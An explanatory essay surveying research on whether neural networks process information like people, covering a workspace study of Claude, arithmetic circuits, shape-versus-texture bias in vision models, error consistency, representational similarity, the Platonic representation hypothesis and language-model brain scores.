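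When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic describes as its higher-order cognitive functions. People similarly speak grammatically without attending to grammar. If Claude also does short sums outside the J-space, that might help explain why it can't report how it does them, but this is only a guess.

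The match with the human theory follows partly from the method. The Jacobian lens selects patterns that the model is ready to verbalize, so it isn't surprising that the model can report them. The same patterns also carry unspoken reasoning and serve many different tasks, which is more informative because the lens didn't select them for that. The experiments that blocked the J-space are stronger evidence still, since they tested what the patterns do.

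The resemblance is functional, and a workspace in a transformer could share information by a mechanism quite unlike the brain's. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Dehaene and Naccache among the outside experts Anthropic invited to respond. They are well placed to judge whether the result fits their theory, though they weren't entirely detached from the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) disclose in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* that they discussed the work with the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show either that Claude has subjective experiences or that it lacks them.

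### How much these methods explain

The percentages in this research can make models sound better understood than they are. Nikankin and colleagues report that the parts they identified account for 96 percent of the model's performance on arithmetic. This means that when they replaced the activity of all the other parts with averages, the right answer's score relative to the other scores stayed nearly as high as in the complete model. The figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understood, or even how much they understood of what those parts do. The same parts may also do other jobs that the experiment didn't test.

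Kantamneni and Tegmark located the units that matter most when GPT-J adds two small numbers, but their formulas only partly explain what those units do. When they kept the 4,587 most important units, about 1 percent of the total, and replaced the rest with averages, the model could still answer 80 percent of the problems. When they also replaced the activity of those units with their formulas, they recovered roughly 75 percent of the performance that the units' real activity gave.

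Nanda and colleagues explained their small transformer far more completely, but this took a lot of manual work on one task, which the network did with one circuit. They expected larger models to use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Nearly three years later, researchers were still arguing about how such small networks combine two numbers. Anthropic's method for Claude can handle richer tasks, such as writing verse, but it misses parts of the computation, which could include other ways of reaching the same answer.

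The choice of problems is also biased. In their patching experiments, both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only problems that the model had answered correctly. This makes sense when the aim is to find out how a model gets the right answer, because errors would add noise. But GPT-J got nearly a fifth of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums wrong, and it may produce its wrong answers by a different mechanism.

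## Object recognition: the same labels from different cues

Researchers could replace the activity inside GPT-J while it was adding, but they can rarely do that to a person. So to compare how people and networks recognize objects, they mostly look for pictures that different processes should label differently. Ordinary photographs are not much use for this because a photographed elephant has both the shape and the skin of an elephant, so a system that used only skin would give the same label as one that used only shape.

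### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether shape or texture matters more when convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognize objects. These networks detect the same small patterns all over an image and combine them over many layers. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, with about 1.3 million in its main training set. Many researchers believed that CNNs trained on it recognized objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into shapes.

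When the team removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never seen anything like a line drawing, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The team therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflicted.

They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and chair, and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They used only photographs that all four of their networks labeled correctly. They then combined objects with textures using style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's record of what is where matches the object photograph and the overall statistics of its patterns match the texture photograph. One of the resulting images showed a cat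 covered in elephant skin.

Ten people saw 1,280 of these pictures, each for a fraction of a second, and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what they had seen. The instructions told them there was no right or wrong answer. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all the answers that matched either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labeled one image an elephant where people saw a cat with strange skin. Yet people and the networks had labeled almost all the original photographs the same way.

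### Where the preference for texture came from

ImageNet turned out to require little knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show how an object's parts fit together. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for the ordinary version.

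The team then gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network scored 10.0 percent and the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0 percent. The retrained ResNet-50 also had a shape bias of 81 percent, up from 22 percent. Its design hadn't changed, so the preference for texture came largely from the original training pictures, in which texture was a shortcut to the label.

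### Larger models, image generators and chatbots

Later models chose shape more often. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their image transformer, ViT-22B, was the closest match yet to human preferences between shape and texture. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) list its shape bias as 87 percent in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*.

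Researchers also turned image generators into classifiers. To label a picture, they added noise to it and had the generator Imagen reconstruct it from the description "a bad photo of a cat", then "a bad photo of a dog", and so on. They then picked the label that gave the closest reconstruction. Imagen chose the label that matched the shape 99 percent of the time, and two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, did so 93 and 92 percent of the time. Individual people ranged from 92 to 99 percent, so the gap between models and people had closed on this measure.

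The gap between humans and models hadn't closed for every kind of model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When these models picked a label from a list, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent. The models date from about 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may differ. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still favored texture in its own test on small images, and that using language in training moved them toward shape.

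A network's measured preference for shape also depends on how the question is worded. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave the shape label 80 percent of the time when Jaini and colleagues phrased each label in one way, and 57 percent when they combined 80 phrasings. Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of a vision-language model between 49 and 72 percent by rewording the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. A network whose score changes this easily must have access to both shape and texture.

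The latest result is the most deflating. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) raised the shape bias of a large CLIP model from 60 to 96 percent, the human average, just by blurring the pictures they gave it, without retraining.

### What the shape score leaves out

Blurring works because it removes fine texture and leaves outlines mostly intact. It can also make a network worse at recognizing objects, and the shape score wouldn't show this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that identifies the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent gets the same score as one that identifies the shape in 80 percent and the texture in 20 percent.

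When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all their training categories, the networks identified the shape in only 4 percent of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21 percent. This is a problem for the original test, because the shape bias it measures describes only about a quarter of these networks' answers.

The pictures also have flaws. A keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks much like a keyboard. In a study with 88 people, Kim and colleagues found much less agreement about what the textures showed than about the shapes. Some people in the original experiment may have chosen the shape because they couldn't identify the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures kept color and bits of outline, and that clicking on icons might have encouraged people to think about shape. According to *Visual Anagrams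 Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing texture from only the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

These criticisms make the size of the difference uncertain, but the difference is probably real. On the same pictures, people answered by shape and ResNet-50 answered mostly by texture. In the experiment with repainted photographs, a change in training largely reversed the network's preference. On cleaner pictures that showed only one cue, Kim and colleagues found that CNNs recognized 46 percent of shapes and 63 percent of textures. So the networks can use shape, but they seem to rely on texture more than people do.

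### Whether two systems make the same mistakes

A more general test doesn't require anyone to guess which cues matter. If two systems work in the same way, they should find the same pictures difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with *error consistency*, written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both label it correctly or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

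expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Suppose two observers each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, we would expect both to be right on 81 and both to be wrong on 1, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 82 pictures, κ is 0. If they agree on 90, κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In that case, five of the ten errors each observer makes are shared, compared with the one expected by chance.

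Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning using a model in which one observer sometimes copies the other and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the proportion of answers copied, so a κ of 0.44 corresponds to one observer copying 44 percent of the time.

On the cue-conflict pictures, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, which then led a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its mistakes were much more like ResNet-50's than like people's. AlexNet, then eight years old, had a slightly higher κ with people than either network, at 0.080.

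Matching errors wouldn't have proved a shared process any more than matching answers do. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so if one calls a bear a dog and the other calls it an oven, that counts as agreement. A κ near zero is more informative than a high one, because two systems that worked alike throughout should share more errors than expected by chance.

Unequal accuracy makes κ harder to interpret. Suppose a person labels 70 of 100 pictures correctly and a network labels 95 correctly. Even if the person also missed all five of the pictures that the network missed, they would be both right or both wrong on only 75. The agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so κ can't exceed 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. A low κ may therefore mean only that the network is better at the task.

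### Closer, but mostly on some kinds of pictures

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, rotated photographs and pictures with added noise. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, though people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The models still made different mistakes than people did.

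More accurate models also made more human-like errors on five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures), but not on the other twelve. The amount of training data seemed to matter more than the network's design, although it wasn't enough by itself. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million pictures, was more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions, had much better error consistency.

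Most models made the same mistakes as one another. The team suspected that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, two copies of one network should agree less when trained on very different pictures than two different networks trained on the same pictures, and the team found evidence that they do. Agreement among several networks is therefore weaker confirmation of a label than it looks, because they may all be using the same misleading cue.

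The table gives later results on the same 17 sets of pictures, as Wolff and colleagues report them. OpenCLIP is the CLIP model they blurred pictures for. The last column shows κ with people, and its first entry is the average κ between people.

| | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
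| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Small differences in the last column may not be meaningful. Klein and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the 2021 results and found it too large to separate any model from its neighbors in the ranking. They did confirm that people agree with one another more than models agree with people. This gap also persists on newer pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for models trained on huge collections from the web, found values between 0.15 and 0.45.

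### Why Imagen looked human

Imagen's results seemed to support Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century theory that the brain perceives by inferring what in the outside world could have caused the signals it receives. A system that can generate pictures could do something similar by checking which object would best explain an image. Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to generate images, or the noise used in training, might have made Imagen more human-like.

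Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler explanation, which is that the Imagen classifier shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, removing fine detail. Shrinking the pictures for OpenCLIP in the same way raised its κ with people from 0.28 to 0.35, higher than Imagen's. Blurring the pictures raised it to 0.37. OpenCLIP doesn't generate images, so a model doesn't need to generate images to match people this well.

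Blurring may work because it makes the network's input closer to what people see. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing also remove fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. When the team filtered the pictures using measurements of human sensitivity to detail, κ was 0.365, about the same as with the best blur. So people and OpenCLIP may have made different errors partly because they started with different information.

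Extreme shrinking can't explain every generator's shape bias. Stable Diffusion received pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and Parti at 256 by 256, yet both had a shape bias above 90 percent. But neither had a higher κ with people than CLIP, so Imagen was the only generator whose errors were unusually human-like.

### What a benchmark can test

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had already argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that good benchmark scores don't test hypotheses about mechanism. A benchmark usually measures how well a network predicts people's responses or brain activity across a large set of pictures. Many cues vary together in such pictures, as shape and skin do in photographs of elephants, so a network can predict people's responses well using cues that people ignore. Bowers and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, as experimental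 psychologists do, and checking whether people and networks react in the same way.

Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Each network combines a design, a training objective and a set of training data, and its failure counts against that combination. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is a poor model of how people choose between shape and texture, but the same design trained on repainted photographs is a better one.

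The Imagen dispute shows that both sides have a point. The benchmark score was real, but nobody could tell from it whether generating images or shrinking them was responsible. Wolff and colleagues found out by changing only the input to a network, the kind of experiment Bowers and colleagues want. They could do this because networks are easy to alter, which is a large part of their appeal as a language for hypotheses.

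But researchers who answer every failure by proposing another network are explaining mismatches away, as Guest and Martin complained. The reply is more convincing when researchers say in advance what a particular network is supposed to explain and which result would refute it. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) at least commits to a remedy.

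### Do better models of pictures make worse models of people?

Early evidence on errors was mixed, although for a while it seemed that vision science could wait for engineers to build more accurate networks. In the 2020 comparison, CNNs that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like errors on silhouettes but less human-like errors on ordinary photographs. Accuracy made no difference for line drawings and cue-conflict pictures.

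Drew Linsley and colleagues argued in *Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology* (2025) that networks at first matched primate perception and brain activity more closely as they became more accurate, but that the match leveled off, and in some cases got worse, as their accuracy approached or passed that of people. Linsley and colleagues think the networks may be finding visual strategies that primates don't use.

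Some decline in error consistency is unavoidable as accuracy approaches 100 percent, because a system that makes no errors can't share any. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ any system could reach with the people in their benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent. Beyond that accuracy, the highest possible κ falls, eventually to zero. This limit doesn't explain a worse match to brain activity, which doesn't depend on shared errors.

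Wolff and colleagues believe the conflict is more fundamental, because a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't. This is plausible, but a network could instead use the same cues as people and apply them more reliably, just as a calculator that added by carrying digits would make fewer mistakes than a tired child using the same method. People would presumably also make fewer mistakes if they could look for longer than 200 milliseconds.

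Developers can also train for human-likeness directly. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) bases its training schedule on how human vision develops, and Wolff and colleagues describe the shape bias of the resulting networks as competitive. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (2025), by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, starts from human judgments instead. People chose the odd one out of three pictures. The researchers trained one model to imitate these choices, used it to judge many more sets of pictures, and adjusted other vision networks to fit its judgments. The adjusted networks agreed more with people about which things are similar and did better on several tests with unfamiliar pictures. Agreement with people on the odd-one-out task is weak evidence of a shared process, since the researchers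 trained for it. The improvement on unfamiliar pictures is more interesting, because the human similarity choices didn't contain the answers to those tests.

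## Whether networks and brains represent the world alike

The odd-one-out task shows which pictures people treat as similar, but it records only their choices. Brain scanners and electrodes get closer to the internal states behind those choices, and researchers can read a network's internal activity directly. But nobody knows which of a network's units, if any, should correspond to a given patch of brain tissue, so researchers mostly use two comparisons that don't require pairing them up.

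### Comparing tables of differences

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares which items each system treats as alike. Researchers show both systems the same items and, for each system, make a table of how far apart its responses to each pair of items are. They then correlate the two tables. Because this compares only distances, one table can come from neurons and the other from a network.

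Suppose system A responds only to how boxy a thing is, and system B only to how furry it is, both on a scale from 0 to 9. A gives a cat 1, a dog 2 and a car 9. B gives them 9, 8 and 0.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 8 | 9 |
| Dog and car | 7 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99, although the systems share no features. Adding a car covered in fur, which scores 9 in both systems, lowers the correlation over all six pairs to about −0.1, because A treats it like the car and B treats it like the cat.

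With only three pairs, two unrelated systems would rank the distances in the same order one time in six. A study with 1,000 pictures compares 499,500 pairs, which largely rules out a match by chance. Adding pictures doesn't solve the problem of boxiness and fur, though, because the two are correlated in almost any collection of ordinary pictures.

### Predicting brain activity from network activity

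The other method is linear prediction. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and tracks blood flow in each one as a sign of activity. For each voxel, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activities *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on:

predicted activity = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*

They choose the weights that work best on some of the sentences or pictures, then test them on the rest. One common score is

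*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction / mean squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. Researchers often call this number a *brain score*. Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would score below 1. Some researchers therefore divide the score by an estimate of the best achievable score.

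This test is easier to pass than RSA, because the fit can give zero weight to units that don't help. One feature can also stand in for another. Subtracting A's boxiness scores from 10 gives 9, 8 and 1, which is close to B's 9, 8 and 0. The furry car would reveal the mistake, since the formula predicts 1 for it and B responds with 9. But testing the formula on new items won't reveal the mistake if they are ordinary rabbits and vans.

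### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks trained separately have a good deal in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and text are like shadows of the same reality, and a good enough network trained on either one would come to represent that reality.

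Researchers compared a vision model with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, then the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption. If three of those captions belonged to the ten similar pictures, the picture scored 0.3. The average over all pictures is the *mutual nearest-neighbor* score.

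Language models that predicted text better tended to share more neighbors with vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but more than eight in ten neighbors still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

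They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. They considered an idealized network that learns to distinguish things that occur close together from random pairs. The best such network represents *a* and *b* so that

similarity of *a* and *b* = log [P(*a*|*b*) / P(*a*)] + constant

For example, if umbrellas appear in 1 percent of scenes but in 20 percent of rainy ones, the ratio for umbrellas and rain is 20. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, the ratio would be 20 in both the pictures and the descriptions, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. In a real example, Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models arrange color words much as people arrange colors by eye. They got roughly the same arrangement from data on which colors occur together in photographs.

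The argument depends on pictures and text carrying the same information, which they usually don't. Huh and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking whether words can convey a total solar eclipse or how a picture could express a belief in free speech. They expect networks to agree more when trained on more tasks, because of the contravariance principle, and when they are larger, because larger networks can get closer to the best solution. They argue that networks prefer simple solutions, increasingly so as they grow, and that this counters the disagreement that spare capacity should otherwise cause.

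### What the networks agree about

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, later found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measures. First, a layer may have several thousand units when the test has only 1,024 captions, and some measures then make even unrelated random numbers look alike. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 chances to match by luck. Larger models tend to have more units and more layers, so both problems make them look more alike.

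To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and found a threshold that only about one shuffle in twenty exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.36 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

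The correction had a large effect on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, uses the similarities between all the items. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbor agreement stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which things are neighbors but not on the whole arrangement. They regard this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbors.

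In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong distinction. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items together, then counted the links two models shared. This measures agreement across the whole collection, and that agreement also survived the correction. It weakened when they required the shared links to have similar lengths. At their middle setting, a link whose length differs by 10 percent between two models gets less than a ten-thousandth of full credit, so low scores there are unsurprising. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models shrank steadily as the requirement tightened. On this account, networks agree on which things are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

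Even agreement about neighbors depends on how many candidates there are. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbors in vision models and those in language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language remained steady for the nearest 1 percent of items, but in a collection of 15 million that includes 150,000 pictures.

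Short captions could explain some of the gap, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language improved until captions reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words. It reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision models when measured with RSA, compared with 83 to 92 percent when measured with CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items.

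Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found something similar. On Wikipedia captions, the best overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.143, while two vision models reached 0.538. About 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the shared structure, although the language models' representations have between 1,536 and 5,120. With cleaner, more detailed captions, the overlap rose above 0.3, which is higher than the overlap between CLIP's own representations of pictures and captions, even though CLIP is trained to match them.

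It is less clear whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests and found that recent models didn't continue the trend. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend continued with informative captions, at least for tests of general and scientific knowledge, but not for a mathematics test. Size also matters less than the original results suggested. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million weights, trained on text that accompanied pictures on the web, had an agreement score of 0.184 with a vision model, while a language model with 72 billion weights scored 0.154.

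*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models by applying different criteria. Most of the results still fit the modest claim that vision and language models sort the world into similar broad categories but arrange things differently within them. The shared categories may partly come from people rather than from the structure of reality, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues raise the related possibility that networks look alike partly because researchers prefer designs that imitate people.

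None of these comparisons involved a brain, but Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks resemble brains, and suggest that both face the same problem of finding structure in images and sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the common representation, then larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models trained on several kinds of data should all match brain activity better. For vision, Linsley and colleagues found that the match levels off as networks become more accurate, which suggests that it won't keep improving indefinitely.

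### Language models and brain recordings

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain activity better. GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, did best, and in one set of recordings it accounted for all the variation that wasn't noise. The team took this as a sign that the brain's language system may also be optimized to predict the next word. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concludes more cautiously that the models and the brain correspond at least to some extent, though not one-to-one.

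Models with random weights, which can't do anything with language, also predicted brain activity fairly well. This should have raised suspicion, but some researchers concluded that the transformer design was itself brain-like.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) and found simpler explanations. In the most important dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner, which took one scan after each sentence. Earlier researchers had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so the fitting data usually included neighbors of a test sentence from the same passage. Brain signals change slowly, so scans taken close together look alike regardless of the sentences' content.

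To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about language, only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. It beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments, and accounted for 82 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in one and 63 percent in the other. GPT2-XL's middle layers gave the worst predictions with the random division but the best when the researchers kept whole passages together.

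A sentence's length and its position in the passage explain the success of the random networks. These two features accounted for 98 percent of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and all of it in the other. An untrained network carries this information because it marks each token's position and because the analysis adds up its activity over the whole sentence, so longer sentences produce larger totals. These recordings therefore provide no evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

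The trained model contained more than that, but not much more. The table shows the share of what the model explained that simpler features could also explain. Each row adds to the features in the row above.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Fixed meanings of individual words | 81% | 90% |
| Meanings that depend on context, such as the two kinds of mouse | 86% | 93% |
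| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The other two sets of recordings were even less favorable. In one, from electrodes on the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 percent of what the trained model explained. In the other, from people listening to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

These figures come from small experiments, with nine and six people in the two summarized above. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that longer recordings from each person might show a larger gap between GPT2-XL and the simple features. The brain scores are still meaningful despite the results in the table. People have to represent what words mean, and a model whose word meanings help predict brain activity has captured something about how they do it. But a list of word meanings could account for most of the model's brain score. Unlike such a list, a language model also combines words,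 and its brain score on these recordings is only weak evidence that the brain combines them the same way.

Better recordings have made the match between language models and brains look more robust, but they haven't revealed more about whether the two use similar processes. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If the match came from next-word prediction, we might expect the surprise of each word to explain why some layers predict brain activity better than others. It didn't, and neither did a measure of how far each layer compresses its information. Shared word meanings remain a plausible explanation for the match.

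Brain scores track some abilities more closely than others. *From Language to Cognition* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, follows models of eight sizes through training, using 34 saved versions. The models' match with the brain's language network, the regions that specialize in language, tracked *formal* competence, such as knowledge of grammar, more closely than *functional* competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. This makes sense if people reason mostly with other parts of the brain. A model can therefore keep getting better at what its users want without becoming more like the language network, which is why the paper's subtitle describes models as outgrowing it. Even so, no model fully accounts for that network on the newer tests, despite the apparently perfect score in 2021.

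### From shared information to a shared process

A high score on either method shows that two systems contain similar information, and a high RSA score also shows that they arrange it similarly. Neither score shows that they use the information in the same way. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms for modular addition, clock and pizza, that both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm then adds the angles, while the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint. Two networks using these different algorithms could still get a perfect RSA score at the circle stage.

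A low RSA score doesn't prove that two processes differ, either. A network might have one unit for boxiness and one for fur. If we multiply the fur unit's activity by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network still calculates the same thing by the same steps, but fur now dominates the distances between items.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare the problem to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements well with a false theory of what moved them. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that a model and a brain can look alike only because they face the same task, descriptions and possible responses. They report that models without Centaur's training on human choices can resemble brain activity as closely as Centaur does.

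More informative tests use items for which the candidate explanations make different predictions. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words and have the same length, so a predictor that adds up fixed word meanings gives the same answer for both, while a language model that represents who is chasing whom gives different answers. If the model also predicted how people's brain responses to the two sentences differ, that would be much better evidence that the model and the brain combine words in the same way than a high average score on ordinary passages. Researchers could find such items systematically by running two models on many sentences and scanning people's brains only for the sentences on which the models' predictions differ most.

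Researchers can also change a model's activity directly. Serre and Pavlick describe experiments in which adding a particular pattern to a language model's activity when it processes "good" makes it produce "bad", and adding a different pattern makes it produce "bueno". The same patterns work in other contexts, so the model seems to represent relations such as "opposite of" as consistent directions. Serre and Pavlick suggest looking for similar directions in brain recordings, which would at least test a specific prediction about people that came from studying a model.

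Finding such directions in the brain would still show only how people represent these relations. To find out what a system does with its representations, researchers have to disrupt them. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) use an approach from neuroscience to identify the units that a language model's performance causally depends on. Researchers can switch these units off in a model, while in people they mostly have to rely on the effects of injury. Some people lose much of their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic. If switching off a model's language units also ruined its arithmetic, that would be evidence that the model is organized differently from a brain, even if it had a high brain score.

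## Whether learning to imitate people produces a human-like process

The most serious objection to the airplane comparison is that language models, unlike airplanes, are trained on examples of the behavior they imitate, in this case text that people wrote. There is no reason to expect an engineer's method to resemble ours unless she copies it. But a network trained to reproduce an enormous amount of human writing might also learn to repeat some of the process the writers used, depending partly on what training rewards.

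### What the next-word objective rewards

The first stage of training, called pre-training, adjusts the weights to reduce the average, over all the text, of

−log *p*(next word | preceding words)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Real models use tokens instead of whole words.) Each of these terms is called a *surprisal*. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty.

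Suppose "36 + 59 =" appears many times in the text, followed by 95 nine times in ten and by 85 the rest of the time. A model that gives 95 a probability of 0.99 and 85 a probability of 0.01 has an average surprisal of 0.47, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.33, the lowest possible. So the objective rewards matching how often people write each answer, whether or not the answer is right.

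A model can improve on this if it can tell what kind of writer produced the text. Suppose half the sums come from careful writers who always put 95, and half from careless ones who put 85 one time in five. The overall error rate is still one in ten, but a model that can distinguish the two groups from the preceding text can lower its average surprisal to 0.25. Training therefore favors the use of spelling, tone and anything else that helps distinguish them.

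The formula doesn't refer to how the model arrives at its probabilities, so it doesn't favor the carrying method over any other that gives the same probabilities. The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are also predictors at this level, since brains predict their next sensory input, but that this doesn't settle how people or models work at other levels.

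After pre-training, recent models also train on solving computer-generated math problems and on giving answers that another model rates highly, neither of which requires imitating anyone. The objection to the airplane comparison therefore applies mainly to what a model learns from human text.

### Predicting people and being one

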